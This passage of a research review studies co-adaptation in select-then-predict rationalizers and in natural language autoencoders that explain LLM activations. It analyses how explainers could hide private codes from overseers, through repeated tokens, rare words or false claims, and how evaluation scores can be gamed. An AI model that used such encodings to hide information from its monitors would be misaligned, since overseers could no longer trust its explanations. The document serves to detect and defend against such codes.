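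A predictor can be too stable. One that ignored its input would be perfectly stable, but a good one should change its answer when "attractive" becomes "ugly" or "not" is removed. Both defences keep the original label whatever words they replace, so they can train the predictor to ignore changes that reverse the meaning. A useful test would include some edits that change the correct label and some that don't, and check that the predictor changes its answer only when the correct label changes.

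## Whether the protection lasts through training

A defence could work early in training and fail later, once the explainer has adjusted to it. Scores for finished models cannot show this, because they cover only one version of the model from each run. Storek and colleagues report only such scores for noise injection, not how the rationales changed between passes through the training data. Liu and colleagues tracked models trained with swapping over time, but only on the beer-appearance reviews.

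### How long the noise-injection runs were

Most of the noise-injection runs made at most five passes through the data, but this still amounted to thousands of network updates. In the argument for noise, each update counts as a new round of the game. The totals below are calculated from the published batch sizes.

| Data set | Most passes allowed | Updates per pass | Most updates in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
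| FEVER | 5 | 6,100 | 30,600 |
| MultiRC | 5 | 1,500 | 7,500 |
| ERASER movie reviews | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Larger film-review set, trained explainer | 5 | 2,500 | 12,500 |

For comparison, 70 passes through the beer-appearance reviews in the swapping study amount to about 18,500 updates. The explainer therefore had a comparable number of updates in which to adjust to the noise on the larger data sets, though it trained on each text far less often.

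Storek and colleagues kept the version of each model with the lowest validation loss, so the published scores may also leave out the end of a run. If that version came from the second pass, the scores don't cover the third, fourth and fifth. Selecting by validation loss is also a poor way to avoid codes. A code that works on the training reviews will usually work on new ones, so learning it lowers the validation loss and makes a version that uses it more likely to be kept.

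The 2023 paper's one claim about time is that the explainer's picture of the predictor stays consistent between any two rounds $i$ and $j$:

$$\tilde f_i(\cdot)\approx\tilde f_j(\cdot).$$

This is a step in the argument for the method, but the paper reports no experiment that measures it. It can't be literally true in the first round, when the explainer has learned nothing about the predictor. Even in later rounds, a consistent picture may not be a good one. For example, an explainer that found a noise-proof code in the first pass and kept using it would satisfy the formula very well.

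### What the smoothness curves show

Liu and colleagues plotted rationale F1 and the predictor's sensitivity (its estimated Lipschitz constant) for each swap rate from 0 to 0.5. Late in training, sensitivity grew far more slowly at a rate of 0.5 than without swapping. They conclude from comparing the two sets of curves that an overfitted predictor keeps the explainer from finding good rationales.

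The curves are good evidence that swapping's effect on the predictor did not wear off during these runs. If the two networks had got around the swapping by relying on a sensitive predictor, the growth in sensitivity should have picked up again. But sensitivity was still growing slowly, and the result comes from one data set. The comparison also can't establish that smoothness caused the better rationales, because the swap rate affects both.

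A smooth predictor can still read a code that is spread over many words. To raise the predicted probability from 0.1 to 0.9 on the basis of one full stop, the predictor has to react strongly to that token, but with ten full stops, each needs to add only 0.08 on average. An explainer that switched from a one-token code to a ten-token code could therefore make the smoothness curve look better.

The rationale scores make this explanation of the beer results unlikely. Annotators had also marked 82% of the words that the explainer selected after training with a swap rate of 0.3. In a review of average length, about four of the 21 selected words would therefore be unmarked, which is enough for a small code but not for one that makes up most of the rationale.

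### How an explainer could adapt to fixed noise

Neither study tested whether an explainer can learn to evade the defence, so the following analysis is based on the replacement rule, not on experiments. The replacement probabilities do not adapt to the explainer's behaviour, so the explainer could have at least two ways to evade the defence.

One way around the noise is to use the word it never replaces, the one with the highest TF-IDF score. In a film review this might be the main character's name, which an explainer could select in positive reviews and leave out of negative ones. The noise would interfere a little, because its random substitutes are often rare words too and the predictor might mistake one for a name. But if the name occurred three times and the explainer selected it each time, the predictor could look for a repeated rare word, which random substitutes would almost never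 produce.

An explainer can also get a signal past the noise by repeating it. If the noise replaces each copy independently with probability $q$, all $n$ copies disappear with probability $q^n$. For three copies and $q=0.3$, this is 2.7%. The next table shows what an explainer would gain from repetition if it identified every label correctly, half of the reviews were positive, and it selected full stops only from positive reviews. The loss is the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor could reach from the signal alone.

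| Full stops selected | Positive reviews in which all are lost | Best accuracy | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 85% | 0.35 |
| 2 | 9% | 95.5% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 98.7% | 0.06 |

Each extra copy lowers the loss, so ordinary training could gradually strengthen such a code. An explainer that selects a fifth of a 500-word review picks 100 words, so it can easily spare three for the code.

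The risk is less serious than it looks in the table, for two reasons. First, real explainers sometimes guess the label wrong, and a code can't be more accurate than the guess it transmits. Second, the explainer has to discover the code during training. If noise makes the one-token version too unreliable to be worth learning, training may never reach the three-token version, so the noise might give lasting protection even though a noise-proof code exists.

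Raising the replacement level during training would help only up to a point. With $q=0.5$, three copies all disappear 12.5% of the time, but five all disappear only 3.1% of the time. The extra noise from a higher level also damages the real evidence. Storek and colleagues mention adjusting the level during training but leave it for later work. A defence that changed its targets, as the attacker network in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* does, would probably be harder to evade.

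An experiment by Hsia and colleagues offers indirect evidence. When they gave their evaluator only the words most typical of a movie review's predicted label, it recovered the correct label for 61.5% of reviews from one token, 77.6% from five and 91.7% from 50. A code made of ordinary sentiment words therefore weakens only gradually as it loses tokens. If noise replaced 30% of such a 100-token rationale, the remaining 70 tokens would probably still be enough to identify the label, although the random substitutes would add some confusion that this experiment did not include. Replacing words works best against short, arbitrary signals and has much less effect on a long signal made of words already associated with the label.

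### What the usual scores would miss

If an explainer did adapt, the measures in the original tests might not reveal it. Rationale F1 falls only slightly when an explainer adds a short coded signal to a good rationale. If it selects 20 words that annotators also marked and then replaces three of them with full stops, its precision is still 85%. On the larger film-review set, the best model trained with noise had a precision of only 24.4%, which leaves far more room for a signal because annotators had not marked about three quarters of the words it selected. Most of those words are probably harmless filler or praise that the annotators passed over, but F1 can't distinguish them from a signal.

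Comprehensiveness is the drop in a model's confidence when the rationale is removed, and sufficiency is the drop when the model sees only the rationale. Both are meant to measure faithfulness directly. In tests by Storek and colleagues, comprehensiveness ranged from −0.01 to 0.03 without noise and from −0.01 to 0.05 with noise, while sufficiency stayed within 0.04 of zero throughout. They conclude only that noise does not seem to make the models less faithful.

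The low comprehensiveness is odd for models meant to show what a prediction depends on. A value of 0.05 means a model with 90% confidence in its label would still have 85% confidence without any of the words in its explanation. This may not be a fault in the models, since film reviews often make the same point several times and the remaining four fifths of the text still contain plenty of opinion.

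A code between the explainer and predictor could also produce near-zero comprehensiveness. Suppose the predictor treats any full stop as a sign of a positive review. Removing the selected full stops from a positive review leaves others behind, so the predictor's confidence hardly changes. Sufficiency would better expose this code. The explainer withholds the full stops in a negative review, so the predictor should respond very differently to the full text and to the rationale. If the predictor itself received the full texts in these tests, the near-zero sufficiency scores are mild evidence against a code this crude, but not against a code in sentiment words, which would push the prediction the same way for the full text and the rationale.

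Both scores are also easy to inflate. Hsia and colleagues trained a detector to recognise whether an input was a complete text, a rationale, or what was left after removing the rationale. This is easy because fragments look nothing like normal writing. They then wrapped a classifier so that it behaved normally on complete texts, but gave full confidence to the expected label on a rationale and no confidence to that label on the leftover text. On movie reviews, the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and explanations stayed the same. For randomly chosen words, it rose from 0.01 to 0.65. Noise injection is not meant to inflate the scores, but it changes how a model treats fragments during training, and this result shows that the scores depend heavily on that treatment.

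### Detecting a code

Puli and colleagues offer a more direct approach, based on their definition of encoding as extra information about the label in the choice of words. In one of their examples, an explainer for medical records selects the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when it is not. Neither feature is related to pneumonia, but the choice between them reveals the diagnosis.

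In a subtler example, the explainer selects a word that only looks like evidence. Given the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", it could infer from "not great" that the verdict is negative, then select "terrible" because that word is more strongly negative. A reader would accept the explanation even though "terrible" describes the writer's day. Noise injection has no particular effect on this, since "terrible" is neither filler nor an arbitrary symbol.

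Puli and colleagues use the definition of encoding to check several existing tests. One of these, ROAR, removes the selected features and trains a new model on the rest. The selection gets the best possible score if the new model does no better than guessing. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* relied on the same idea when it trained a predictor on the words that the explainer had left out. Puli and colleagues prove that a selection can get a perfect score on this test and still encode. In their coin-flip example, the explainer selects only the flip that matters, so the remaining features don't help a new model predict, but the selection doesn't show the flip that determined its choice.

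EVAL-X, the evaluator trained on random selections, does better, but it achieves only what Puli and colleagues call weak detection: when the explanation can be any length, the selection with the highest EVAL-X score never encodes. Strong detection would require every non-encoding selection to score above every encoding one. EVAL-X does not meet this requirement when the length of the explanation is limited, as it nearly always is in text systems.

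Their alternative, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

$$\text{STRIPE-X}=\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y\mid x_v)\big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[I(y;E_v\mid x_v)\big].$$

Here $x_v$ is the selected features with their values, and $E_v$ is one if the explainer would make exactly this selection and zero otherwise. The mutual information $I$ measures how much information $E_v$ adds about the label $y$ beyond what $x_v$ provides, and it is zero for a selection without encoding. The weight $\alpha$ was 20 in all the experiments. With two equally common labels, a selection without encoding scores at least −0.69, the score for guessing, so a lower score indicates encoding.

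The table gives the scores for their four-patch pictures, where a colour decides which photograph matters. Higher scores are better.

| What the explainer selects | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the photograph that matters | No | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the same photograph | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| The photograph that matters, without the colour | Yes | −0.41 | −0.87 |
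| The patch that best suggests the label already inferred | Yes | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| A patch whose position signals the label | Yes | −0.69 | −5.95 |

EVAL-X detects the pure position code, scoring it no better than guessing, but it ranks the other two codes above the honest explainer that always selects the same photograph. STRIPE-X scores all three codes below −0.69.

In their Llama 3 test, they told the model to list every word it had relied on. Each review had one adjective for the writer's day and one for the film, and some ended with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. In more than 70% of cases, Llama selected the adjective that applied to the film but left out the closing sentence that determined which adjective it was. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78. No explainer and predictor were trained together in this test, so evidence of encoding alone does not prove co-adaptation. To attribute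 encoding to joint training, one would have to show that encoding increases during that training.

STRIPE-X would be difficult to apply to real reviews because it needs a classifier that predicts whether the explainer would make one exact selection. There are more than $10^{25}$ ways to select 22 words from a review of 145, so almost every selection would occur only once. For Llama, the STRIPE-X paper used only the five most common selections. According to the paper, poor estimates can also distort the score in either direction, since a large $\alpha$ magnifies errors in the penalty and a small one lets some codes pass.

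### Rationales that move while the label stays

Protection should also last after training, when the model is given texts that differ a little from those it trained on. In *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024), Zhang, Kong and colleagues examined how easily small additions to a text change the rationale without changing the predicted label. They tested five select-then-predict systems, including the plain model, FR and DR, on five data sets. All five systems were vulnerable. The explainers tended to drop words they had previously selected and to select meaningless words or the added ones.

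On the beer reviews, 57% of the affected examples from the plain model moved towards commas, full stops and similar tokens. The predictor may have learned to read a label from punctuation. But nearly all the annotated beer-appearance reviews are positive, so a predictor that leans towards "positive" when it receives no evidence would also keep its prediction.

Stronger encoders, training on human rationales, and training meant to keep predictions stable under altered input all failed to solve the problem. The last failure matters for noise injection, which also trains for stable predictions, because a predictor can learn to tolerate stray words without the explainer learning to avoid them. However, Zhang and colleagues did not test noise injection or swapping, and neither defence is claimed to protect against deliberately altered text. Zhang and colleagues add that overlap with human highlights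 may miss shifts in the explainer's selections, because an explainer can select different words and keep the same F1.

### The missing test

To find out whether protection lasts, researchers would need to save the explainer at regular points in training and give its rationales to an independent evaluator each time. Existing tests are similar but don't do this. Liu and colleagues tested their frozen predictors on human rationales, but they did so only after training had finished, and they didn't test the explainer.

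Most of the method already exists in research on how artificial agents develop a language. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, studied games in which a speaker network sends a message about an object and a listener network reconstructs the object from the message. They split the shared loss into an information term and a co-adaptation term, much as the swapping study does for rationales. To estimate the two terms, they froze both networks and trained a new listener from scratch on the speaker's messages until it stopped improving. The new listener's loss estimates how ambiguous the messages are, and the original listener's extra loss estimates how far it falls short of the best possible reconstruction.

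Rita and colleagues followed both terms through training and found that the usual set-up consistently overfits in the co-adaptation term. The two networks agree on what messages mean for the training objects but not for all objects. When they limited this overfitting, the languages became more structured and worked better on new objects. The result doesn't carry over directly to explainers, because an explainer has to choose from a text, while these networks invent their messages freely. It does show that co-adaptation can be measured while it develops.

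A new predictor can learn a code too, so a test for rationales would need three losses at each checkpoint $t$, all on texts outside the training set and with the noise switched off. Let $L_{\text{own}}$ be the loss of the explainer's own predictor, $L_{\text{new}}$ that of a new predictor trained on the frozen explainer's rationales, and $L_{\text{ind}}$ that of an evaluator that has never trained on this explainer's output. Two differences are then informative:

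$$L_{\text{own}}(t)-L_{\text{new}}(t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad L_{\text{ind}}(t)-L_{\text{new}}(t).$$

The left-hand term is the co-adaptation term from the language games. If it is large, the original predictor predicts less accurately from the rationales than a new predictor would. The right-hand term measures information that a predictor can use only if it has learned how the explainer selects text. With perfect predictors, this term would be zero exactly when the explainer does not encode, as Puli and colleagues define encoding. In their coin-flip example, the evaluator's loss is 0.441. A predictor trained on the selections can reach 0.325 because it infers the hidden flip from which of the other two flips it receives, so the hidden information is the difference, 0.116.

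Real evaluators are imperfect, so the right-hand difference will rarely be zero, even if the explainer has not co-adapted with the predictor. How the difference changes during training therefore matters more than its size. If noise gives lasting protection, the difference should stay flat with noise and grow without it. If the explainer adapts to the noise, the difference with noise should start low and grow later, perhaps after validation loss reaches its minimum. The runs would have to continue well past five passes to show this. Human rationales and random words from the same reviews, given to the same evaluator, would provide baselines.

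Jethani and colleagues' EVAL-X could serve as the evaluator, provided it isn't used in training or in choosing which version to keep. Hsia and colleagues found that anyone with access to the evaluator can find a single token in a review that makes it output the desired label, so an explainer selected for good evaluator scores might just learn to exploit the evaluator's quirks. An explainer that encodes the label in sentiment words can also pass the evaluator, so people should read a sample of rationales from early and late checkpoints and guess the labels.

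Checking whether the protection lasts through training would take a moderate amount of computing time. On the larger film-review set, a noise-injection run took about 110 minutes on one graphics processor, and testing took 70 seconds. Saving 20 checkpoints from each of five seeds, with and without noise, would give 200 sets of rationales, which a trained evaluator could process in about four hours. Training a new predictor on each set might take up to 370 hours, but using only five checkpoints per run would reduce this to about 90 hours. Storek and colleagues estimate that their whole study used 500 hours.

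## When the explanation is free text written by a language model

An explainer that selects words is limited to those in the text it is explaining, but a language model that writes its own explanation can use any words, so it has many more ways to pass on information that a reader would miss. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a prominent system that writes its own explanations, describing in English what another language model represents internally at a chosen point in a text. Before releasing its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers work, used the system to look for inferences the model had made but not stated, such as that someone was testing it.

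### From an activation to words and back

A language model turns each token of a text into a list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. The list at a given layer is called an activation. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model used in much of the follow-up research, each activation has 3,584 numbers.

A natural language autoencoder has two parts, an explainer and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the model under study, the target model. The explainer (called an activation verbalizer in the paper) receives one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor takes the predictor's place, but instead of predicting a label, it tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. The target model stays frozen.

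With $g_\theta$ for the explainer, $f_\omega$ for the reconstructor, $h$ for the activation and $z$ for the explanation, the two parts minimize

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim g_\theta(\cdot\mid h)}\Big[\big\lVert h-f_\omega(z)\big\rVert_2^2\Big].$$

The reconstruction error is the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. All activations are first scaled to length 1, so only their direction matters. Results are usually reported as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average activation. The finished systems reach 0.6 to 0.8.

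The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Gradients can't pass through the explainer's choice of words, just as they can't pass through a binary mask, so the explainer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller reconstruction error.

The loss rewards any wording that the reconstructor has learned to use, even if it is false or unreadable. A single full stop can signal a film review's label, but it could not convey thousands of numbers, so the simplest codes are useless here. But the loss also encourages the explainer to encode information in every word, including words that look like filler to a reader.

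### Keeping the explanations readable

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use two safeguards. The first is a supervised warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 summarizes many snippets of text, focusing on what a model would need to predict the next words. The explainer then learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to recover the activations from the summaries. Joint training begins only after this stage, when the fraction of variance explained is about 0.3 to 0.4. In early experiments without the warm start, the explanations in some runs became garbled while reconstruction kept improving.

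The other safeguard is a penalty for drifting away from the language of the warm start. In simplified form, the explainer maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim g_\theta(\cdot\mid h)}\Big[-\big\lVert h-f_\omega(z)\big\rVert_2^2\Big]-\beta\,D_{KL}\big(g_\theta(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,g_0(\cdot\mid h)\big),$$

where $g_0$ is the explainer as it was after the warm start and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Strings of nonsense are expensive because $g_0$ would hardly ever write them.

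A code made of ordinary words can incur a much smaller penalty. Suppose $g_0$ assigns probability 1/8 to each of eight place names at some point in an explanation. Always writing one particular name then adds $\ln 8\approx 2.1$ to the divergence, whether that name is correct or a signal for something else. The penalty favours the true word only where the warm start has already made it more likely.

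The warm start also has a lasting influence on what the explanations claim. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes an experiment in which Michael Zhang and Alex Turner warm-started one system on deliberately implausible descriptions. By the end of training, it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normally trained system. An automated judge found 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normally trained system. That second figure had started at 21%, so joint training made the normally trained system's claims less plausible while its reconstruction improved.

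To look for a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered finished explanations and measured how much worse reconstruction became. Paraphrasing the explanations, translating them into French or shuffling their bullet points did little harm, and the harm did not grow during training. Condensing an explanation to two or three sentences did much more harm, but a summary also leaves out real information. The researchers conclude that their main runs show little evidence of a code, but they think enough optimization would probably produce one eventually.

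### Codes made of ordinary words

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found such codes in a small synthetic setting where the truth is known exactly. In one of its two scenarios, a program fills a fixed story template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, each drawn at random from 8 to 20 options. A small language model trains on 120,000 of these stories. The explainer then describes one of the model's activations, taken after the name, place and object have appeared but before the activity and ending.

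Dingeto changed each claim in an explanation while leaving the others intact, and measured the drop in the reconstruction score. This score is 0 at chance level and 1 for a perfect match. In the following example, the score before any change was 0.94.

| Part of the story | Truth | Explanation | Drop in score when the claim is changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
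| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The reconstructor hardly used the one true claim and relied on three false ones. The word "paint" mattered most. The activation cannot contain the activity, because the program picks it at random and the model has not yet reached it, so the word must have given the reconstructor other information.

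Dingeto calls wording a private code if it is false, the reconstruction depends on it, and only this explainer and reconstructor share the convention. All five standard training runs developed such codes. To check that the conventions were private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with an independent evaluator. In the parts of the story that carried codes, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims kept their effect, so the drop was not simply due to a weaker evaluator.

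The explainers in these runs also started with supervised training on correct descriptions, and this did not prevent the codes. But the setting probably makes codes easy to develop, because there are so few possible words that the reconstructor sees each one thousands of times and can quickly learn a private meaning for it. An explainer that writes about ordinary web text rarely repeats itself that much.

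These codes would also survive a paraphrase test. A faithful paraphrase of "Mia is at the market with a mirror" would keep both the market and the mirror. Dingeto obtained nearly the same results with an independent evaluator trained on differently phrased stories that shared only the key words. A paraphrase test can detect a code in the choice of synonyms, the punctuation or the style, but not one in the claims themselves. Anthropic's paraphrase results therefore don't rule out a code in the claims.

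### What the released explanations convey

Dingeto also tested the system that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. Changing the explanations in various ways had these effects on its reconstruction score:

| Change to the explanation | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Synonyms for some words | 0.70 |
| Function words such as "the" masked | 0.72 |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 |
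| Content words masked | 0.04 |

The score depends mainly on the content words, and most rewording does not lower it much. Yet when Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time, only about 2% of the changes noticeably lowered the score. The explanations seem to work by conveying the gist of a text, and their details seem to matter little to the reconstruction.

The 2% is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. In a control where the activation was known to encode a certain topic, a similar procedure recovered the topic only 28% of the time. The result also depends on edits that leave the surrounding text unchanged. One of the two language models Dingeto tried as editors often rewrote that text too, which made the share of claims that mattered look about seven times as large.

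Many of the details are false as well. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the explanations from four released systems against the source texts and found that between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. When they trained new systems on three open models, the share of such claims rose as reconstruction improved, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate in their own runs.

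A false claim can still help the reconstructor. One source text in the study gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gives "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The last two contain parts of the correct surname. The explainer may have kept part of the spelling, which the reconstructor could use but a reader would mistake for a fact. Lek and colleagues did not test this, so the resemblance could be a coincidence.

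The explanations do carry information that an outside model can use. Lek and colleagues gave them, without the source text, to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a language model that had no part in the training. It correctly answered 79% to 86% of questions about properties such as the text's topic or language, and it picked the true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Explanations that relied mainly on a private code would not have allowed this. But an explanation can do well on these tasks by conveying the gist of the text, while still using some of its details as a code.

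Denamganaï describes a closer equivalent of the evaluator swap, in which Audrey Anurin gave explanations written for one open model to the reconstructor of another. The explanations remained usable, but the loss in quality was equivalent to undoing 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Some of that gain may come from a private convention, and some from legitimate information about how one particular model represents a text, which would not help another model's reconstructor.

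### Identifying an activation without describing it

Two critiques from October 2026 argue that even if the explainer and predictor shared no private code, an explanation could allow a good reconstruction of the activation and still be false. Training rewards explanations that identify their activation, as a fingerprint identifies a person, but someone overseeing an AI system needs a correct description.

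Denamganaï used the reconstructor from a released system for Qwen2.5-7B to score explanations of activations from 40 conversations. The first test compared each explanation with eight taken from other conversations, and the reconstructor scored the correct one higher in all 320 comparisons. The second test compared each explanation with versions that changed a single claim, for instance by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The original scored higher only 60.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 47% to 73%), where guessing would give 50%.

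The reconstructor was more sensitive to the explanation's wording than to the truth of its claims. Altering one claim increased the error of the rebuilt activation by 0.06 degrees on average, whereas a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. Both increases are small compared with the original error of 22 degrees.

The 60.2% is hard to interpret because Denamganaï had to assume the original explanation was true. Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims from the released Qwen2.5-7B explainer were unsupported or contradicted. If "trademark" was already wrong, changing it to "copyright" replaces one error with another, and even a perfectly accurate judge would have no basis for preferring either. The low score may partly reflect false originals. A fairer test would alter only claims that someone had first checked against the conversation.

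Denamganaï also looked for a private dialect by having an outside model rewrite the explanations. The typical rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as substituting another conversation's explanation would. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2% as far, which Denamganaï takes as a sign that any convention lies in the word order. That inference is weak because word order also carries ordinary meaning, as in "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". The outside model and the explainer also both came from Qwen2.5-7B, so the rewrites might preserve conventions that the two models share.

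Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the philosophical version of the argument. They imagine an explanation which claims that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The claim about the words may be enough for the reconstructor, in which case the claim about the decision could be false or missing without affecting the score. But an overseer can learn what the model is doing only from the claim about the decision.

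They prefer to test an explanation by changing the model's internal state and observing what it does. In earlier research, a model answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with one of California, it answered "Sacramento", as expected if the model used that representation to work out the capital.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report tests of this type too. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version of the explanation, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then switched to a mouse-related rhyme about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such results link explanations to behavior. They object that the evidence comes from the intervention, while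 the training objective and the usual score measure only reconstruction. Interventions also take work, and nobody can run one for every sentence an explainer writes.

### Changing what the systems train on

Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model so that there is less need for a code. The method, RECAP, adds small linear predictors, or heads, that try to read chosen facts directly from the activation. With $\psi$ for the target model's parameters, $\phi$ for those of the heads and $y$ for the chosen facts, training minimizes

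$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\psi)+w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{head}}(h_\psi,\,y;\,\phi).$$

The left-hand term is the usual next-word prediction loss, and $w$ is the weight on the other term. The model has to keep the chosen facts in a form that a simple reader can recover. Researchers then train a new explainer and reconstructor on the model's activations in the normal way.

In the synthetic stories, the new explainers stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and none of the five runs developed a code. The target model's loss rose by only 0.001. Three more runs, in which the heads covered only part of the content, also developed no codes.

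The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. With heads for 64 chosen words, 44% of the words the explainer stated were true of the text, compared with 6% without the heads. But the share of stated words that the reconstruction depended on was still 33 percentage points higher than the share that were true, down from 42. RECAP made the explanations more truthful, but the reconstructor still relied on false wording.

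RECAP also has to be part of the target model's own training, so it can't explain a finished model without changing it. Most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the heads, although applying them at every tenth step preserved much of it. And someone has to choose the facts in advance, whereas free-text explanations are attractive because they can mention things nobody thought to look for.

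Lek and colleagues change the reconstructor's task and leave the target model unchanged. In their system, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. Suppose an activation can point up, down, left or right, and the explanation says only that it is horizontal. An ordinary reconstructor has to commit to one direction. Left and right average out to zero, so its expected loss is 2, the same as with no explanation. If the reconstructor also has a noisy copy that could be either "right" or "up", the explanation shows that the answer is "right" and earns a reward.

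The table compares Flow-NLA with ordinary training on the same three models. Accuracy is the share of questions about the source text that the outside model answered correctly.

| Target model | False or unsupported claims: ordinary | False or unsupported claims: Flow-NLA | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
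| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA makes fewer false claims and is about as informative, but most of its claims are still false or unsupported. During training, it adds noise to the activation, whereas Storek and colleagues add noise to selected words. Flow-NLA leaves the explanation unchanged, so any code in the wording would be preserved. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may still favour unsupported wording.

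Denamganaï proposes a more direct change, a training term that rewards the system for scoring a true explanation above a similar false one. Nobody has reported results from it yet. It would need explanations known to be true, which are easy to obtain for claims about the text and very hard to obtain for claims about what the model intends.

### Perturbation as a test and as a defence

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Dingeto, and Denamganaï all paraphrased or shuffled explanations after training. This can reveal that a reconstructor relies on particular wording, but it doesn't train the explainer to avoid that wording. To prevent co-adaptation, the perturbation would have to happen during training, as it does in noise injection. No published study appears to have trained an explainer and reconstructor on paraphrased or shuffled explanations.

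The method would be simple to set up. A separate language model $P$ would rewrite each explanation $z$ as $z'$ before the reconstructor received it, and the explainer's reward would become

$$\mathbb{E}_{z'\sim P(\cdot\mid z)}\Big[-\big\lVert h-f_\omega(z')\big\rVert_2^2\Big].$$

Reinforcement learning needs only the score, so no gradient has to pass through the paraphraser. The main drawback would be the compute needed to run another language model on every sampled explanation. Shuffling bullet points would take almost no compute, but shuffling individual words would destroy too much meaning.

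Liu and colleagues' objection to noise injection would also apply to paraphrasing, since the explainer would be rewarded for words it did not write. The problem is small if the paraphrase is faithful, but a paraphraser that cleaned up garbled passages or corrected mistakes would make it worse, because the explainer could write badly and still be rewarded.

Such training should make codes based on synonyms, punctuation or sentence order unreliable. The released systems seem to depend little on such codes, so the benefit might appear only in longer or more intensive training, where Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect codes to emerge. The training would do little about the codes in Dingeto's stories. It could even move a code from the wording into false claims, where it is harder to notice. Surviving a paraphrase would also stop being useful evidence, because the system would have been trained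 to survive paraphrasing.

Rewarding the explainer through independent reconstructors would address codes in the claims more directly, since the explainer would get no reward for a private code that the reconstructors had not learned. In the synthetic stories, these reconstructors could learn from descriptions known to be correct. Nobody has correct descriptions for the activations of a real language model, and the closest substitute is another model's guess, like the summaries used in the warm start.
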